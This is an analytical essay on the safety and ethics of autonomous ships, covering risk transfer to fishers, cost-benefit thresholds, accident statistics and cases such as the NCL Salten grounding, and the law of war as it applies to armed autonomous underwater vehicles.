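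Fishers and cargo ships may once have had such an arrangement, since both endanger others and both need the sea. The company has changed the terms in its own favour and could restore the balance by giving the fishers something in return. According to DNV, IMO's safety committee recommended that governments require more domestic fishing boats to carry radios and the transmitters that show a boat's identity and position to nearby ships. The company could pay for this equipment on boats in the waters where it operates, which might protect the fishers from other ships too. If the fishers had to buy it themselves, they would be paying to reduce a danger that the company created.

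### The case for adding up

Refusing to add up risks across groups can lead to more deaths. If 1,000 ships made the same change for 20 years, there would be 20 fewer deaths among crews and ten more among other seafarers. A rule against increasing the risk to any group would forbid the change, preventing the ten deaths but allowing the 20. The crew members who would die matter as much as the other seafarers, and they have the same reason to want a rule that protects them.

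Society also accepts some transfers of risk. Menon and Alexander cite compulsory vaccination, which saves many lives but harms a few vulnerable people. In their view, a transfer of risk needs its own justification even when the total risk falls, but they do not say such transfers are always wrong.

Defenders of adding up can also appeal to impartiality. A person who didn't know whether they would be a sailor or a fisher would prefer the ship with two crew, because it gives them a lower chance of dying. Over many decisions, a person's gains in some cases may also make up for their losses in others. This argument is much weaker if the same people keep losing. Fishers who face more danger from cargo ships, then from autonomous ferries, and then from survey vessels have little reason to expect that they will benefit later.

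Menon and Alexander describe two ideas of fairness that can help with such choices but can conflict. "Fairness in improvement" means a similar reduction in every risk. The ship with two crew fails this test because one risk falls and another rises. "Fairness in outcome" means bringing all risks to a similar level, so the largest take priority. A sailor's risk of 1 in 10,000 is still more than 30 times a fisher's risk from this ship, so someone who favours fairness in outcome might accept the transfer of risk.

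The arguments for adding up show that a small increase in one group's risk can be justified. But a transfer of risk is hardest to defend when those who profit from it could cheaply avoid it. The arguments therefore do not excuse the company in the example, which could undo most of the increase for US$2,000 a year.

Anyone adding up risks and benefits also has to decide whom to count. Tärnholm and Liwång observe that an uncrewed military vehicle may look better to a navy that counts only its own troops than to someone who also counts civilians and the opponent's troops. The law of war has its own test for weighing harm to civilians, but the question of whom to count also arises in peacetime. For example, a shipping company that counted only its employees would consider the ship with two crew a large improvement.

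### Money, jobs and the environment

A common unit makes it possible to trade lives against things that seem quite different. In the example, the extra danger to other seafarers is 0.0005 deaths a year, or US$4,350 at the proposed threshold. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does US$100 of damage, the company could offset this danger on paper by burning about 14 tonnes less fuel in a cargo ship, which would cut emissions by 44 tonnes. Many people would object that lower emissions are good but don't help a fisher who drowns.

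The price of a life is itself a choice. Germany and IACS cite the Life Quality Index, a measure that combines income and life expectancy, as one way to update the threshold. A common version of the resulting formula is

V = g × e × (1 − w) ÷ 4w

where g is yearly income per person, e is life expectancy and w is the share of life that people spend working. With an income of US$60,000, a life expectancy of 80 years and one-eighth of life spent working, V is US$8.4 million. With an income of US$6,000 and everything else the same, it is US$840,000. A company that used local incomes would therefore have to spend only a tenth as much to protect fishers in a poor country. A single worldwide threshold avoids this, and is fairer to seafarers, who come from many countries and often share the same ship.

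Injuries also need a conversion, and the severity scale that Germany and IACS propose as an example counts a severe injury as a tenth of a death and a minor one as a hundredth. The scale does not include jobs. Participants in the *MASS 2020 Workshop* asked, but did not settle, how to rank human life, the environment and cargo, and whether protecting human life should be an "untouchable priority".

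Hansson lists the lack of a common measure among the basic problems of cost-benefit analysis, and doubts that a value from one setting can simply be applied in another. The wage people accept for dangerous work doesn't show what a stranger may pay to endanger them.

The usual reply is that people put a price on safety whether they admit it or not. If IMO required a fire-safety measure that cost US$20 million per death averted and rejected a collision-avoidance measure that cost US$2 million, it could save more lives by spending the money on the second measure instead. Stating the price at least makes the inconsistency visible. This is a good reason to use a threshold when comparing safety measures, but a weaker reason to merge everything else into one sum.

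An older dispute about marine research shows an alternative. Larbey and colleagues describe a large experiment, planned in 1996, that would have opened and closed parts of the Great Barrier Reef to fishing in order to measure the effects. Opponents compared the damage to logging an old forest, while ecologists argued that the knowledge would make up for it. Neither side could have calculated how much damage to the reef the knowledge would justify. The controversy led to a report on research ethics, and in 1997 to an ethics committee with members from varied backgrounds. A committee can be biased or mistaken, but it has to hear the people who disagree and explain its decision to them. A shipping company could also report deaths, jobs and emissions separately and explain which losses it considers acceptable and why.

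### Worst cases and expected cases

People who agree on what to count can still make the wrong comparison, for example by comparing a new system's worst case with the old system's expected case. Tärnholm and Liwång warn against this and attribute it partly to a division of labour. In their analysis of underwater vehicles, legal and ethical discussion deals mainly with limits and worst-case scenarios, while discussion of technology and tactics deals with plausible risks and gains. They also cite the philosopher Matthew Talbert's observation that blame gets far more attention than praise, and they say that people judge a machine's mistake much more harshly than a human's.

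A fair comparison matches worst case with worst case and expected deaths with expected deaths. In the example, the worst case for the ship with two crew might be a collision with a passenger ferry that kills 100 people, but a crewed ship can hit a ferry too. The expected deaths are 0.0011 a year for the ship with two crew and 0.0016 for the crewed ship. If the company's critics compared the first ship's worst case with the crewed ship's expected deaths, no autonomous ship could ever be judged safer.

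Supporters of precaution have a good answer in the precautionary principle, which participants also raised at the *MASS 2020 Workshop*. It holds that uncertainty about a serious danger is no excuse for failing to guard against it. The figure for crewed ships rests on long experience, whereas the figure for a new kind of ship rests largely on models and assumptions. An error too small to notice could reverse the comparison. The ship with two crew saves 0.0005 lives a year. If its yearly chance of causing a ferry disaster with 100 deaths were 5 in a million higher than the crewed ship's, and the estimate had missed this, the entire saving would disappear. That is one additional disaster in 200,000 years of operation, and a fleet of 100 ships would need 2,000 years to accumulate that much experience. It can therefore be sensible to focus on the worst case when nobody can check the estimate.

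Software adds a further reason for caution, because a faulty update could affect every ship in a fleet on the same day, whereas different crews mostly make different mistakes at different times.

The usual way of ranking hazards in a Formal Safety Assessment can hide such events. Analysts give each accident a severity index and a frequency index, and add them together. In the version that Germany and IACS propose, these are

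severity index = 3 + log S

frequency index = 6 + log F

where S is the number of deaths, with injuries counted as fractions, F is the number of accidents per ship per year, and the logarithms are to base 10. A ferry disaster that kills 100 people once in 100,000 years scores 5 + 1 = 6. A minor injury once in ten years scores 1 + 5 = 6 as well. The two accidents have the same expected harm, so the ranking treats them as equal, although the estimate for the disaster is far less certain. The example scale in the guidelines also stops at a severity of 4, which stands for ten deaths. Germany and IACS propose higher scores for larger disasters, and want analysts not to discard catastrophic events merely because they are extremely rare and no historical data exist.

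A precautionary rule should take into account the harm that precaution itself causes, as well as the dangers of change. If the company waited ten years before converting a fleet of 100 ships, the delay would lead to half a death on average. That is a small loss compared with a disaster that could kill 100, if waiting rules one out. For work that regularly kills crew members, the same delay could lead to many deaths, and the uncertainty would have to be much greater to justify it.

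Tärnholm and Liwång suggest gaining experience with unarmed vehicles first, which addresses both concerns if companies choose the early uses well. A small unarmed underwater vehicle is unlikely to hurt anyone, so its operator can learn from its failures with little harm. But those lessons may not apply to a ship in a busy strait, among ferries and fishing boats that the vehicle never encountered.

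Some developers may want to start in the busy strait anyway, arguing that early accidents will make later ships safer. Menon and Alexander call this a "long-term risk benefit" approach. They would allow it only as a refinement of other approaches and with an explicit justification, since the system's risk may not be as low as reasonably practicable in the meantime. The objection about who bears the risk applies here too, because the people in today's fishing boats would face the extra danger mostly for the benefit of people at sea years later.

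## Are autonomous ships safer than crewed ones?

Too few autonomous ships have sailed yet to show that they have fewer accidents than crewed ones, and the best-known autonomous ships kept a crew on board. Taking people off a ship keeps them out of danger, which may prove to be the largest safety benefit. Any further benefit is an estimate, usually based on the accident record of crewed ships.

### The record of crewed shipping

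Accidents at sea killed 37 people in 2024, according to EMSA's *Annual Overview of Marine Casualties and Incidents 2025* (2025), which the European Maritime Safety Agency compiles from the reports of EU countries, Iceland and Norway. That was the lowest figure in ten years. From 2015 to 2024 the total was 609, and 86.5% of the dead were crew members. Falls killed 166 people, more than a quarter of the total. Better navigation would not have saved most of them, but a ship without a crew has nobody on board to fall. (The figures include fishing vessels, which will need people on deck for a long time yet.)

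The Nautilus Federation, a group of seafarers' unions, reports two deaths and 111 injuries among crews in British merchant shipping in 2025. Investigators classed five of 880 occurrences as very serious.

Worldwide figures come mostly from insurers. Allianz Commercial's *Safety and Shipping Review 2026* counts 2,818 incidents in 2025 on ships of more than 100 gross tons, 16% fewer than the year before, and 43 ships lost. Losses averaged 111 ships a year from 2016 to 2020 and 70 a year from 2021 to 2025. Crewed shipping is therefore getting safer, so an autonomous ship that was only as safe as the crewed ships of 2016 would be less safe than crewed ships today.

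In 2025, 1,505 incidents began with damaged or failed machinery, more than half of the total. There were 260 collisions and 218 fires or explosions. Navigation software could prevent many of the collisions, but it does not stop an engine from breaking down, and a crewless ship has no engineer aboard to repair it.

### What the human-error figure counts

Supporters of autonomous ships often say that human error causes about 80% of accidents. EMSA's current figure is 78.8%, but it measures something else.

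Investigators divide an accident into events, such as a human action or an equipment failure, and list the factors that contributed to each event. EMSA counts a factor as part of the "human element" if it meets either of two conditions:

- It contributed to an event that was a human action.
- It was itself a form of human behaviour, whatever kind of event it contributed to.

The first condition covers 64.5% of all factors. The second adds 14.3 percentage points, mainly from human behaviour that contributed to equipment failures. For example, if a mechanic skips an inspection and a pump later breaks, the skipped inspection counts as part of the human element. The same failure could happen on an autonomous ship, which also has pumps and mechanics.

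The summary of EMSA's report describes 78.8% as the share of investigated accidents that involve the human element, but the detailed chapter shows that it is the human element's share of contributing factors. The two shares can differ widely. Suppose one accident has eight contributing factors, all human, and another has two, neither of them human. The human element then makes up 80% of the factors but appears in only half of the accidents. The figure also weights trivial and decisive factors equally, and it covers only investigated accidents. The agency's members opened 1,123 investigations in ten years, compared with 26,751 reported occurrences.

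Even a perfect count of accidents involving human error would not show how many of them automation would prevent. It would leave out the accidents that crews avert and the new ones that automation causes.

### Two officers asleep

The case for automation is strongest in accidents like the grounding of the container ship NCL Salten. At 05:06 on 22 May 2025, the 135-metre ship ran aground near Trondheim, Norway, a few metres from a house. It was travelling at about 16 knots with 16 people on board, gCaptain reports. The second officer told police that he had fallen asleep while alone on watch, according to SWZ Maritime (2025). None of the crew was hurt, but the people in the house had to move out for months because the ground beneath it might slide.

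A ship's bridge has an alarm that sounds unless the officer on watch regularly shows that they are awake. The Maritime Executive's *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded* (2025) reports that Norwegian inspectors confirmed the alarm was off on the container ship that ran aground at Byneset. Prosecutors charged the captain with switching it off and taking its key to his cabin, which he had admitted to the coastal authorities, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Kaptein og navigatør tiltalt etter grunnstøtingen på Byneset*. He had gone off watch five hours before the grounding. In court he said that a problem with the cargo and the ship's depth in the water had distracted him, and that he forgot to turn the alarm on. The court gave him a 30-day suspended sentence, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Kapteinen dømt til 30 dagers betinget fengsel etter grunnstøtingen på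 Byneset*. NRK's *Kapteinen erkjenner straffskyld for grunnstøtingen i Trondheim* (2026) reports that the second officer still denied criminal negligence in July 2026.

Software does not fall asleep, and a system that only followed the planned route would probably have kept NCL Salten off the shore. A working alarm might have done the same at a tiny fraction of the cost. Groundings are common enough for this to matter. DNV counts about 90 a year in Norway since 2013, and about 100 in each of the two most recent years it covers. A fair comparison would set an autonomous ship against a crewed ship whose owner has spent some of the same money on alarms, rest and a second person on the bridge. The captain's mistake could also happen ashore, where someone in a control centre might silence an alert while dealing with another problem and forget to turn it back on.

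A similar case in the Baltic ended differently. The chief officer of the cargo ship Kairit sent a sailor off on a routine safety check and then fell asleep on the bridge. The watch alarm was also off. By 06:50 the ship was 1.5 nautical miles off course and heading for the Danish coast. The master came to the bridge, found the officer asleep with other alarms ringing, and corrected the course. The *MV Kairit Final Safety Investigation Report* (2025), by Malta's marine investigators (MSIU), recommends measures against fatigue and a review of crewing.

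One person on Kairit nearly caused an accident and another prevented it. Accident statistics record the errors that cause accidents far better than the actions that prevent them. Shipping companies have to report near misses only internally, and they rarely publish them because the reports contain sensitive business information, as Hansa (2021) explains in an article on one company that opened its files to researchers. The evidence used to argue for replacing crews therefore leaves out most of what they do to keep ships safe.

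Counting the accidents that crews prevent can change whether autonomous ships come out safer. Suppose a crewed fleet has 100 accidents, 80 of which involve human error, and its crews stop another 200 dangerous situations from becoming accidents. Suppose also that software would prevent 60 of the 80, that the software and its operators ashore would catch 170 of the 200, and that faults in the new system would cause 10 accidents. The fleet would then have 100 − 60 + 30 + 10 = 80 accidents. That is 20% fewer, although human error was involved in 80% of the original accidents. If the new system caught only 140 of the 200 dangerous situations, the fleet would have 110 accidents, 10 more than before.

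Allianz Commercial reports that one source of these new faults, interference with satellite navigation, played a part in recent collisions and groundings. An officer who distrusts the position on the screen can look out of the window, but software needs another sensor and a way to detect that the first may be wrong. Montewka, Wróbel and colleagues (2018) also warn in *Challenges, solution proposals and research directions in safety and risk assessment* that autonomous ships bring hazards of their own, which designers have to deal with before the ship is built.

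### Re-running old accidents without a crew

Because there are so few autonomous ships to study, some researchers examine accidents on crewed ships and ask what would have happened with nobody on board. The best-known attempt is *Towards the assessment of potential impact of unmanned vessels on maritime transportation safety*, by Wróbel, Montewka and Kujala (2017). They reviewed a hundred accident reports and asked whether each accident would have happened if the ship had been uncrewed and, if so, whether the consequences would have been different.

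They concluded that collisions and groundings would probably become less frequent. But other accidents, such as fires and structural failures, could do much more damage, because there would be no crew aboard to close doors, start pumps, fight fires and rig repairs. A related paper, *Towards the Development of a Risk Model for Unmanned Vessels* by Wróbel, Krata and Montewka, points out that an uncrewed ship's survival depends on whether its designers foresaw the accident, and possibly on equipment that people ashore can operate.

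The finding about fires is plausible, but it applies more strongly to some ships than to others. According to Allianz Commercial, fires on very large ships often overwhelm the crew, who leave before the salvage team arrives. A crew makes the most difference when a fire is small and noticed early. An empty ship can also flood a burning engine room with extinguishing gas at once, without waiting to check that everyone is out.

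A more basic weakness is that the method samples only accidents on crewed ships. It can identify accidents that would not happen without a crew, but it misses the voyages that ended safely only because someone was aboard. The researchers also have to imagine how the missing software would have behaved, and it is easy to assume that it would have worked. The 2017 results are best read as a guide to which kinds of accident might become rarer and which might become worse, rather than as a forecast of the total.

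Later work has tried to be more quantitative. *Addressing the Accidental Risks of Maritime Transportation* tries to estimate how much each class of accident would change. De Vos, Hekkenberg and Valdez Banda, in *The Impact of Autonomous Ships on Safety at Sea*, avoid much of the guesswork by looking at loss of life. They argue that safety at sea will increase even if autonomous ships have just as many accidents, because fewer people will be on board.

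The most secure argument for uncrewed ships is that they have no crew aboard to be killed or injured. This holds as long as the software isn't much worse at navigating than a person. But it protects only the seafarers who would have been aboard, not people in a fishing boat or a house on the shore. Whether an uncrewed ship meets a standard of equivalent safety therefore depends on whether the regulator counts those people's deaths separately from the crew's.

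### What has actually sailed

Yara Birkeland, an 80-metre electric container ship in Norway, is the most prominent example. It carries fertiliser from a factory in Porsgrunn to the port of Brevik, 11 nautical miles away. According to Kongsberg, which supplied its technology, the plan when the ship was launched in 2021 was to test it for two years and then have it certified as an autonomous ship.

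The Yara Birkeland made its first fully autonomous voyage in March 2023, under human supervision. About two years after the ship entered service, three people were still on board to monitor it, down from five at the start, and the crew was about to fall to two. Its owner, Yara, said regulatory issues were the reason people were still on board. An operator ashore in the town of Horten also monitored the ship and two others, Marit and Therese, which carry freight across the Oslo fjord for the grocery wholesaler ASKO. Kongsberg says people remained on the bridge at all times, as the law required.

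When a crew and a shore operator supervise an autonomous ship, a good safety record reflects the performance of the software and the people together. If a sailor on the bridge prevents accidents by correcting the software once a month, the ship's record makes the software look safer than it is. To show how safely the ship would operate on its own, the company would have to publish how often people intervened and what would have happened if they hadn't.

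Autonomous passenger ferries have even less of a track record. Kongsberg planned to deliver two to Stockholm by late 2024. Researchers have learned a good deal about human takeovers from the canal ferry milliAmpere2, but mostly in a simulator.

Research craft have gone further with nobody on board, and their failures have tended to be mechanical. A mechanical fault ended the Mayflower Autonomous Ship's first attempt to cross the Atlantic in 2021, and in 2022 the small trimaran had to divert to the Azores for repairs before it reached Canada. Britain lost the underwater survey vehicle Autosub2 beneath an Antarctic ice shelf in 2005, but none of these failures hurt anyone.

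### How much experience would be enough?

Suppose serious accidents happen at a constant average rate of λ per hour, independently of one another. The chance of getting through n hours without one is

P(no accidents) = e^(−λn)

A ship with a poor rate can still be lucky for a while. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for λ:

λ = ln(20) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

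After 3,000 hours without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as one per 1,000 hours (the 95% upper bound).

To show that an autonomous ship has no more than one serious accident per 100,000 hours, its owner needs to run it for 300,000 hours without any. That is about 34 years for one ship that never stops. A single accident, which could easily be bad luck, raises the requirement to about 474,000 hours, or 54 years.

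Yara Birkeland sailed on average two and a half times a week for about an hour each time, or 130 hours a year (260 if that count leaves out return trips). At 130 hours a year, the ship would need about 2,300 years to sail the required 300,000 hours. Five years without a serious accident, or 650 hours, would rule out only rates worse than about one accident every 217 hours, which is already far worse than any shipping company would tolerate from a crew.

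One accident per 100,000 hours is also a lenient target. EMSA's figures give roughly 147 reported occurrences a year per 1,000 cargo ships, and about 31% of occurrences across all ship types are serious or very serious. If that share holds for cargo ships, a crewed cargo ship has a serious or very serious accident about once every 22 years, or 190,000 hours. Showing that an autonomous ship matches that rate would take 66 ship-years without such an accident. Very serious accidents, which include those involving a death or the loss of the ship, make up only 2.7% of occurrences, so showing a match for those would take about 750 ship-years without one.

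A fleet of 34 ships in constant operation could collect 300,000 hours in one year, but those hours can be pooled only if the ships all run the same software in similar conditions. Each major update changes the system under test, and hours in a quiet Norwegian fjord are poor evidence about safety in the Strait of Malacca. Simulators can supply millions more hours, but only for situations that somebody thought to simulate. For some years, the case for an autonomous ship will have to rest mainly on its design, its tests and the number of people it keeps out of danger, with its accident record as a weak check.

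### Fuel, emissions and cost

Yara claims that its ship replaces 40,000 diesel truck journeys a year, and its chief executive put the saving at 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, as gCaptain reported at the ship's debut. The truck figure looks too high for the service that Yara later described. The ship holds 120 standard containers, according to Yara, so 130 full sailings a year would move 15,600. Even if each container had needed its own truck and the empty return trip counted as a second journey, the ship would replace only 31,200 journeys. Yara probably based its claim on a busier timetable.

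More importantly, the emissions savings come from using batteries and moving cargo off the road. An electric ship with an ordinary crew would bring nearly all of them, so weighing these savings against the risks of autonomy overstates what autonomy contributes.

Autonomy itself can save fuel and money if it removes the whole crew. *Addressing the Accidental Risks of Maritime Transportation* describes significant gains from leaving out cabins, the galley and other living space. A ship with a reduced crew saves wages but keeps most of its living quarters, because even two sailors on a long voyage need beds, food, heating and a lifeboat.

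Some of the wages also move ashore. Staffing one seat in a control centre day and night takes 168 hours of work a week, or about five employees once holidays and illness are included. If those five people watch one ship, they may cost as much as the sailors they replaced. If they watch three ships, the cost per ship falls by two-thirds, but human control of each ship is weaker.

### Crew shortages and seafarers' jobs

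Autonomous ships may not ease the shortage of seafarers in the short run, though companies often present them as an answer to it. Allianz Commercial expects the industry to struggle to recruit and keep crews, and it lists automation among the causes of the growing demand for skilled workers. A partly autonomous ship may need fewer people, but ones with rarer skills, which would not help an owner who already can't find engineers.

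Recruitment is hard partly because of working conditions. Employers left more than 6,000 seafarers stranded in 2025, a record, and the conflict around the Strait of Hormuz exposed some 20,000 to danger. Uncrewed ships would spare people both risks. Better enforcement of seafarers' rights would also help prevent abandonment, and it would help crews on the tens of thousands of ships that will not become autonomous soon.

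The evidence on jobs is so far anecdotal. Yara Birkeland's crew was due to shrink from five to two, and one of the three jobs, the electrician's, was moving ashore rather than disappearing. Kongsberg's operator in Horten said that "the new generation of gamers needs jobs too". Shore work lets people go home after a shift, and it may suit some who would never go to sea. But the new jobs will not necessarily go to those who lose the old ones. A sailor from the Philippines whose family depends on wages from the ship cannot take a job at a control centre in Norway without the training and the right to work there.

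## Does arming a vessel change the answers?

Arming an autonomous vessel changes what people need to control. An armed vessel may kill people even when it works as planned, whereas an ordinary autonomous ship does so only when something goes wrong, so people become responsible for decisions to use force as well as for accidents. Arming a vessel also changes how they may weigh harm against benefit, because the law of war has its own test for attacks.

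### One harbour, two missions

Tärnholm and Liwång set their two AUV missions in a fictional archipelago with narrow straits, fishing grounds and a demilitarised zone. Southland is in conflict with Northland, and Eastland is neutral. The small unarmed vehicle travels from Southland to the waters outside a Northland harbour, records which ships come and go, and brings the information home. The armed vehicle goes to the edge of Northland's territorial waters and may attack designated ships that use the harbour.

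Tärnholm and Liwång refer to the vehicle as the technical layer, the organisation that uses it as the sociotechnical layer, and the law and ethics that apply to both as the governance layer.

The technical layer changes least. Armed or not, the vehicle has to find the right harbour, avoid other vessels and fishing nets, stay out of the demilitarised zone and recognise ships. But arming it makes errors much more serious. Suppose 200 ships pass the harbour mouth in three weeks, four of them designated warships, and the software classifies each ship correctly 99% of the time. It will probably pick out all four warships, along with about two of the other 196. An unarmed vehicle would return with a list of six ships for an analyst to check, whereas an armed one with enough weapons would attack all six, and a third of its targets would be wrong. The armed vehicle also has to decide how much force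 to use, relying on short-range sensors and unable to consult anyone.

In the sociotechnical layer, arming mainly affects command. Tärnholm and Liwång think control of the unarmed vehicle matters mostly for the success of the mission, since a small vehicle can do little harm. An armed vehicle is a danger to everyone nearby even if it never fires. Navies already use weapons they can't call back, such as torpedoes, but a person decides to attack just before the launch. The AUV may select a target from its own observations weeks after anyone last gave it an order. Its endurance, purely an advantage when it gathers information, becomes a problem when it is armed. If Southland and Northland agreed a ceasefire on the tenth day, nobody could send the vehicle an order to stop.

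In the governance layer, the law of the sea and the rules for avoiding collisions apply to both missions. The armed mission must also satisfy the law of war's rules on attacks. Of these, distinction and proportionality are the hardest for autonomous weapons to meet. The unarmed mission still carries political risk. In *When Robots Rule the Waves?*, Sparrow and Lucas (2016) cite the legal scholar Rob McLaughlin's view that a foreign underwater vehicle in a country's territorial waters might justify an armed response. A navigation error could therefore draw Eastland into the conflict even if the vehicle carried only cameras.

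Tärnholm and Liwång advise starting with unarmed vehicles, but this would help only partly. Analysts could compare the first vehicle's log with other records of the harbour's traffic and measure how often the vehicle mistook one ship for another, but they would learn nothing about how it would respond to a surrendering ship.

### Distinction and proportionality

Distinction requires fighters to direct their attacks only at combatants and military targets, and to take care to limit harm to civilians. It forbids a deliberate attack on a civilian ferry even if sinking the ferry would end the war.

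Under the proportionality rule, an attack on a legitimate target is unlawful if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive in relation to the military advantage. This test differs in structure from the risk-benefit principle, although its name makes the two sound closely related.

| | Risk-benefit principle, on its broadest reading | Proportionality in the law of war |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | Harm to anyone | Harm to civilians |
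| Benefit that counts | Benefit to anyone | Military advantage to the attacker |
| Reason to refuse | The harm exceeds the benefit | The harm is excessive in relation to the advantage |
| What people assess | Operating the vessel | Each attack |

Suppose the armed AUV could sink a frigate as it leaves the harbour. The attack would probably kill 60 of the frigate's sailors and two civilians in a pilot boat alongside. Under the legal test, the attacker weighs the two civilian deaths, but not the sailors' deaths, against the value of putting the frigate out of action. If the attacker instead added up everyone's gains and losses, all 62 deaths would count, and Northland's loss would roughly cancel Southland's military advantage. The attack would then pass only if it prevented greater harm, for instance by shortening the war.

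The purpose of this difference is to give enemies a rule they can both accept. They disagree about who should win, so they could never agree on a calculation that included the value of victory, but they can agree to limit what either may do to civilians. Complying with the rule shows only that a particular attack is not forbidden on this ground, not that using an armed vessel is worthwhile.

The moral principle is stricter than the legal one because, as Sparrow and Lucas hold, it also counts the lives of combatants. In their example, an army attacks a base full of enemy troops who pose no immediate threat, knowing that the enemy has signed an agreement to surrender the next day. Sparrow and Lucas consider the attack disproportionate even if it harms no civilians.

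A commander can't make the judgment about the pilot boat three weeks in advance, but could give the AUV a fixed rule, such as never to attack when another vessel is within 500 metres. The rule would protect the pilot boat, but it would also stop an attack on a very important target because of an empty barge 400 metres away, and allow an attack on a minor target carrying civilian passengers. Proportionality requires someone or something to compare the harm and advantage of each particular attack, and a distance limit only approximates that comparison.

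### Does the sea make these judgments easier?

Arming a vessel changes the answers in some ways. Sparrow and Lucas point out that the open ocean has few civilians, and that radar and sonar distinguish warships from civilian vessels better than sensors on land distinguish soldiers from civilians. The distinction is easiest to make in attacks on submarines, because few submarines are civilian and those mostly work around oil rigs and cables. Naval battles also involve fewer units than land battles, so it might be easier for a computer to estimate the advantage of an attack.

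These points favour a vehicle that hunts submarines in mid-ocean. They help much less in Tärnholm and Liwång's harbour, where ferries, fishing boats and neutral ships share narrow waters.

Sparrow and Lucas also describe targets that are difficult anywhere at sea:

- A warship may belong to a neutral country. Its size and guns don't settle whose it is, so the attacker may have to infer this from how it has behaved.
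- An enemy ship may have surrendered, which it can show by its movements or with lights and flags.
- A ship may be too badly damaged to fight or even to signal surrender.
- A merchant ship may be carrying enemy troops, and an autonomous weapon is unlikely to be able to search it.

A navy could avoid some of these mistakes by programming the vehicle to attack only ships that are firing. As Sparrow and Lucas note, this would make the vehicle much less useful for denying an area to the enemy.

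In 2016, Sparrow and Lucas doubted that computers would soon understand the world well enough for such cases. Sparrow thought judgments of proportionality would remain beyond machines for the foreseeable future, while Lucas thought machines might eventually make them better than people do. AI has advanced so much since then that Sparrow's forecast is weak grounds for a permanent ban. But better reasoning can't replace missing information, such as a flag that a submerged vehicle can't see because it relies on sonar.

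Whether failing to notice a surrender is a crime may depend on whether the AUV is a vessel or a weapon. Sparrow and Lucas call it a tragedy but not a crime when a torpedo destroys a ship that surrendered after the torpedo was launched, whereas a warship firing on a ship that has clearly surrendered is a war crime. A navy might therefore prefer to classify its AUV as a long-range torpedo. That classification is hard to accept for a vehicle that roams for weeks, and Sparrow and Lucas suggest that a delay of days between launch and attack could make such a weapon too indiscriminate.

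Classifying an armed autonomous vessel as a weapon also invites comparison with mines. International law prohibits drifting mines that do not disarm themselves within an hour, because they endanger all shipping. CAPTOR, an American device moored to the seabed, detects submarines by their sound and launches a torpedo at them. Yet navies have had versions of it since 1979 without much international protest. Sparrow and Lucas warn against drawing broad conclusions from this, since CAPTOR stays in one place, targets only submarines and had killed no civilians when they wrote. A roaming weapon that attacks surface ships might frighten merchant ships away from a whole region, even if the chance of a mistaken attack were tiny.

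### Rescue, pollution and the duty to check

Seafarers have a duty to help people lost at sea, including enemies after a battle, if they can do so without serious danger to themselves. An uncrewed vessel has nobody aboard to endanger, so the duty might be stronger for it than for a crewed ship. But nobody expects a cruise missile to pick up survivors. Sparrow and Lucas suggest that larger armed vessels could at least carry inflatable rafts or emergency beacons, although using these might reveal a submarine's position. If the duty applied only to vessels with rescue equipment, a navy could escape it by leaving the equipment out, so the duty has to influence how the vessels are designed.

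Damage to the environment makes proportionality harder to judge at sea. Wind and tides can carry oil and debris a long way, and people disagree about how much a reef or a spawning ground is worth. An attacker targeting the frigate would have to predict where its fuel would drift and then weigh the damage to a fishery against the military gain. More computing power may improve the prediction, but it won't settle how much damage the gain would justify.

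The law also requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to find out what they are about to hit. For a crewed submarine, surfacing to look may be too dangerous to count as feasible. An uncrewed vehicle could surface, use active sonar or contact a human for approval without risking a crew. Sparrow and Lucas consider the argument that a human must therefore approve every attack, which would make fully autonomous attacks unethical. The best reply is that losing the vehicle could endanger friendly forces that depend on it. This is convincing when the vehicle is protecting a convoy, but much less so when it is waiting outside a harbour and could let a doubtful target go.

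### Could autonomous weapons save lives?

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that they could make war less deadly. Tärnholm and Liwång quote Altmann and Sauer's observation that such weapons feel "neither fear nor stress" and do not overreact, so they might prevent some atrocities. Autonomous weapons also keep a navy's own sailors out of danger. Sparrow and Lucas write that removing crews from submarines wherever possible is arguably a moral imperative.

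The argument depends on how navies would use the weapons. Suppose a navy's crewed submarines kill five civilians in every 100 attacks and its autonomous ones would kill three. If the navy carried out 200 attacks instead of 100 because it no longer had to risk its crews, civilian deaths would rise from five to six. In a joint appeal with the United Nations in August 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, warned against weapons that make it easier to wage war. One way autonomous weapons could do that is by keeping crews out of danger.

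Still, nobody can rule out that autonomous weapons would reduce civilian deaths overall, so someone who opposes them in every case needs an argument that doesn't depend on the number of civilian deaths.

### The dignity argument

On this view, a person who kills deliberately must at least recognise the victim as a human being and decide that the killing is justified. A machine only matches sensor data to a description of a target. Killing people this way therefore wrongs them, soldiers included, even if the machine kills fewer people than a human would. An ICRC expert said that weapons aimed at people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations" (JURIST, *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules*, 2026). Carolyne Mélanie Régimbal, a United Nations disarmament official, said that the decision to take a life must always remain with a human (The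 Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

This objection is separate from the worry about responsibility gaps. Even if a commander accepted full responsibility for the armed AUV, its victims would still have died without anyone deciding to kill them in particular.

Critics can reply that naval war has rarely met this standard. A submarine commander who fires at a sonar contact knows nothing about the sailors aboard, and nobody decides to kill the particular crew whose ship hits a mine. Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that the commander at least decides to attack that ship at that moment, and they can accept that mines are wrong too.

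A harder objection is that if autonomous weapons really halved civilian deaths, more civilians would die if they were not used, and those victims might well care more about staying alive than about who or what made the decision. Defenders of the dignity argument have a precedent for ignoring the number of lives saved, since distinction forbids sinking the ferry whatever the benefit. But distinction protects civilians from deliberate attack, whereas a ban for the sake of dignity could leave more of them dead. The argument gives a strong reason to keep a human decision wherever possible, but it is less convincing as proof that no number of lives saved could justify giving one up.

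It also applies awkwardly to ships. The AUV targets the frigate, but it can't sink the frigate without endangering everyone aboard. A rule that banned only weapons aimed at people might leave the armed harbour mission legal.

### Where states stand at the end of 2026

No treaty yet specifically requires human control of weapons. Since the campaign for "meaningful human control" began in 2013, governments have discussed the subject mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which states can add protocols on particular weapons. They decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. They last adopted a protocol in 2003.

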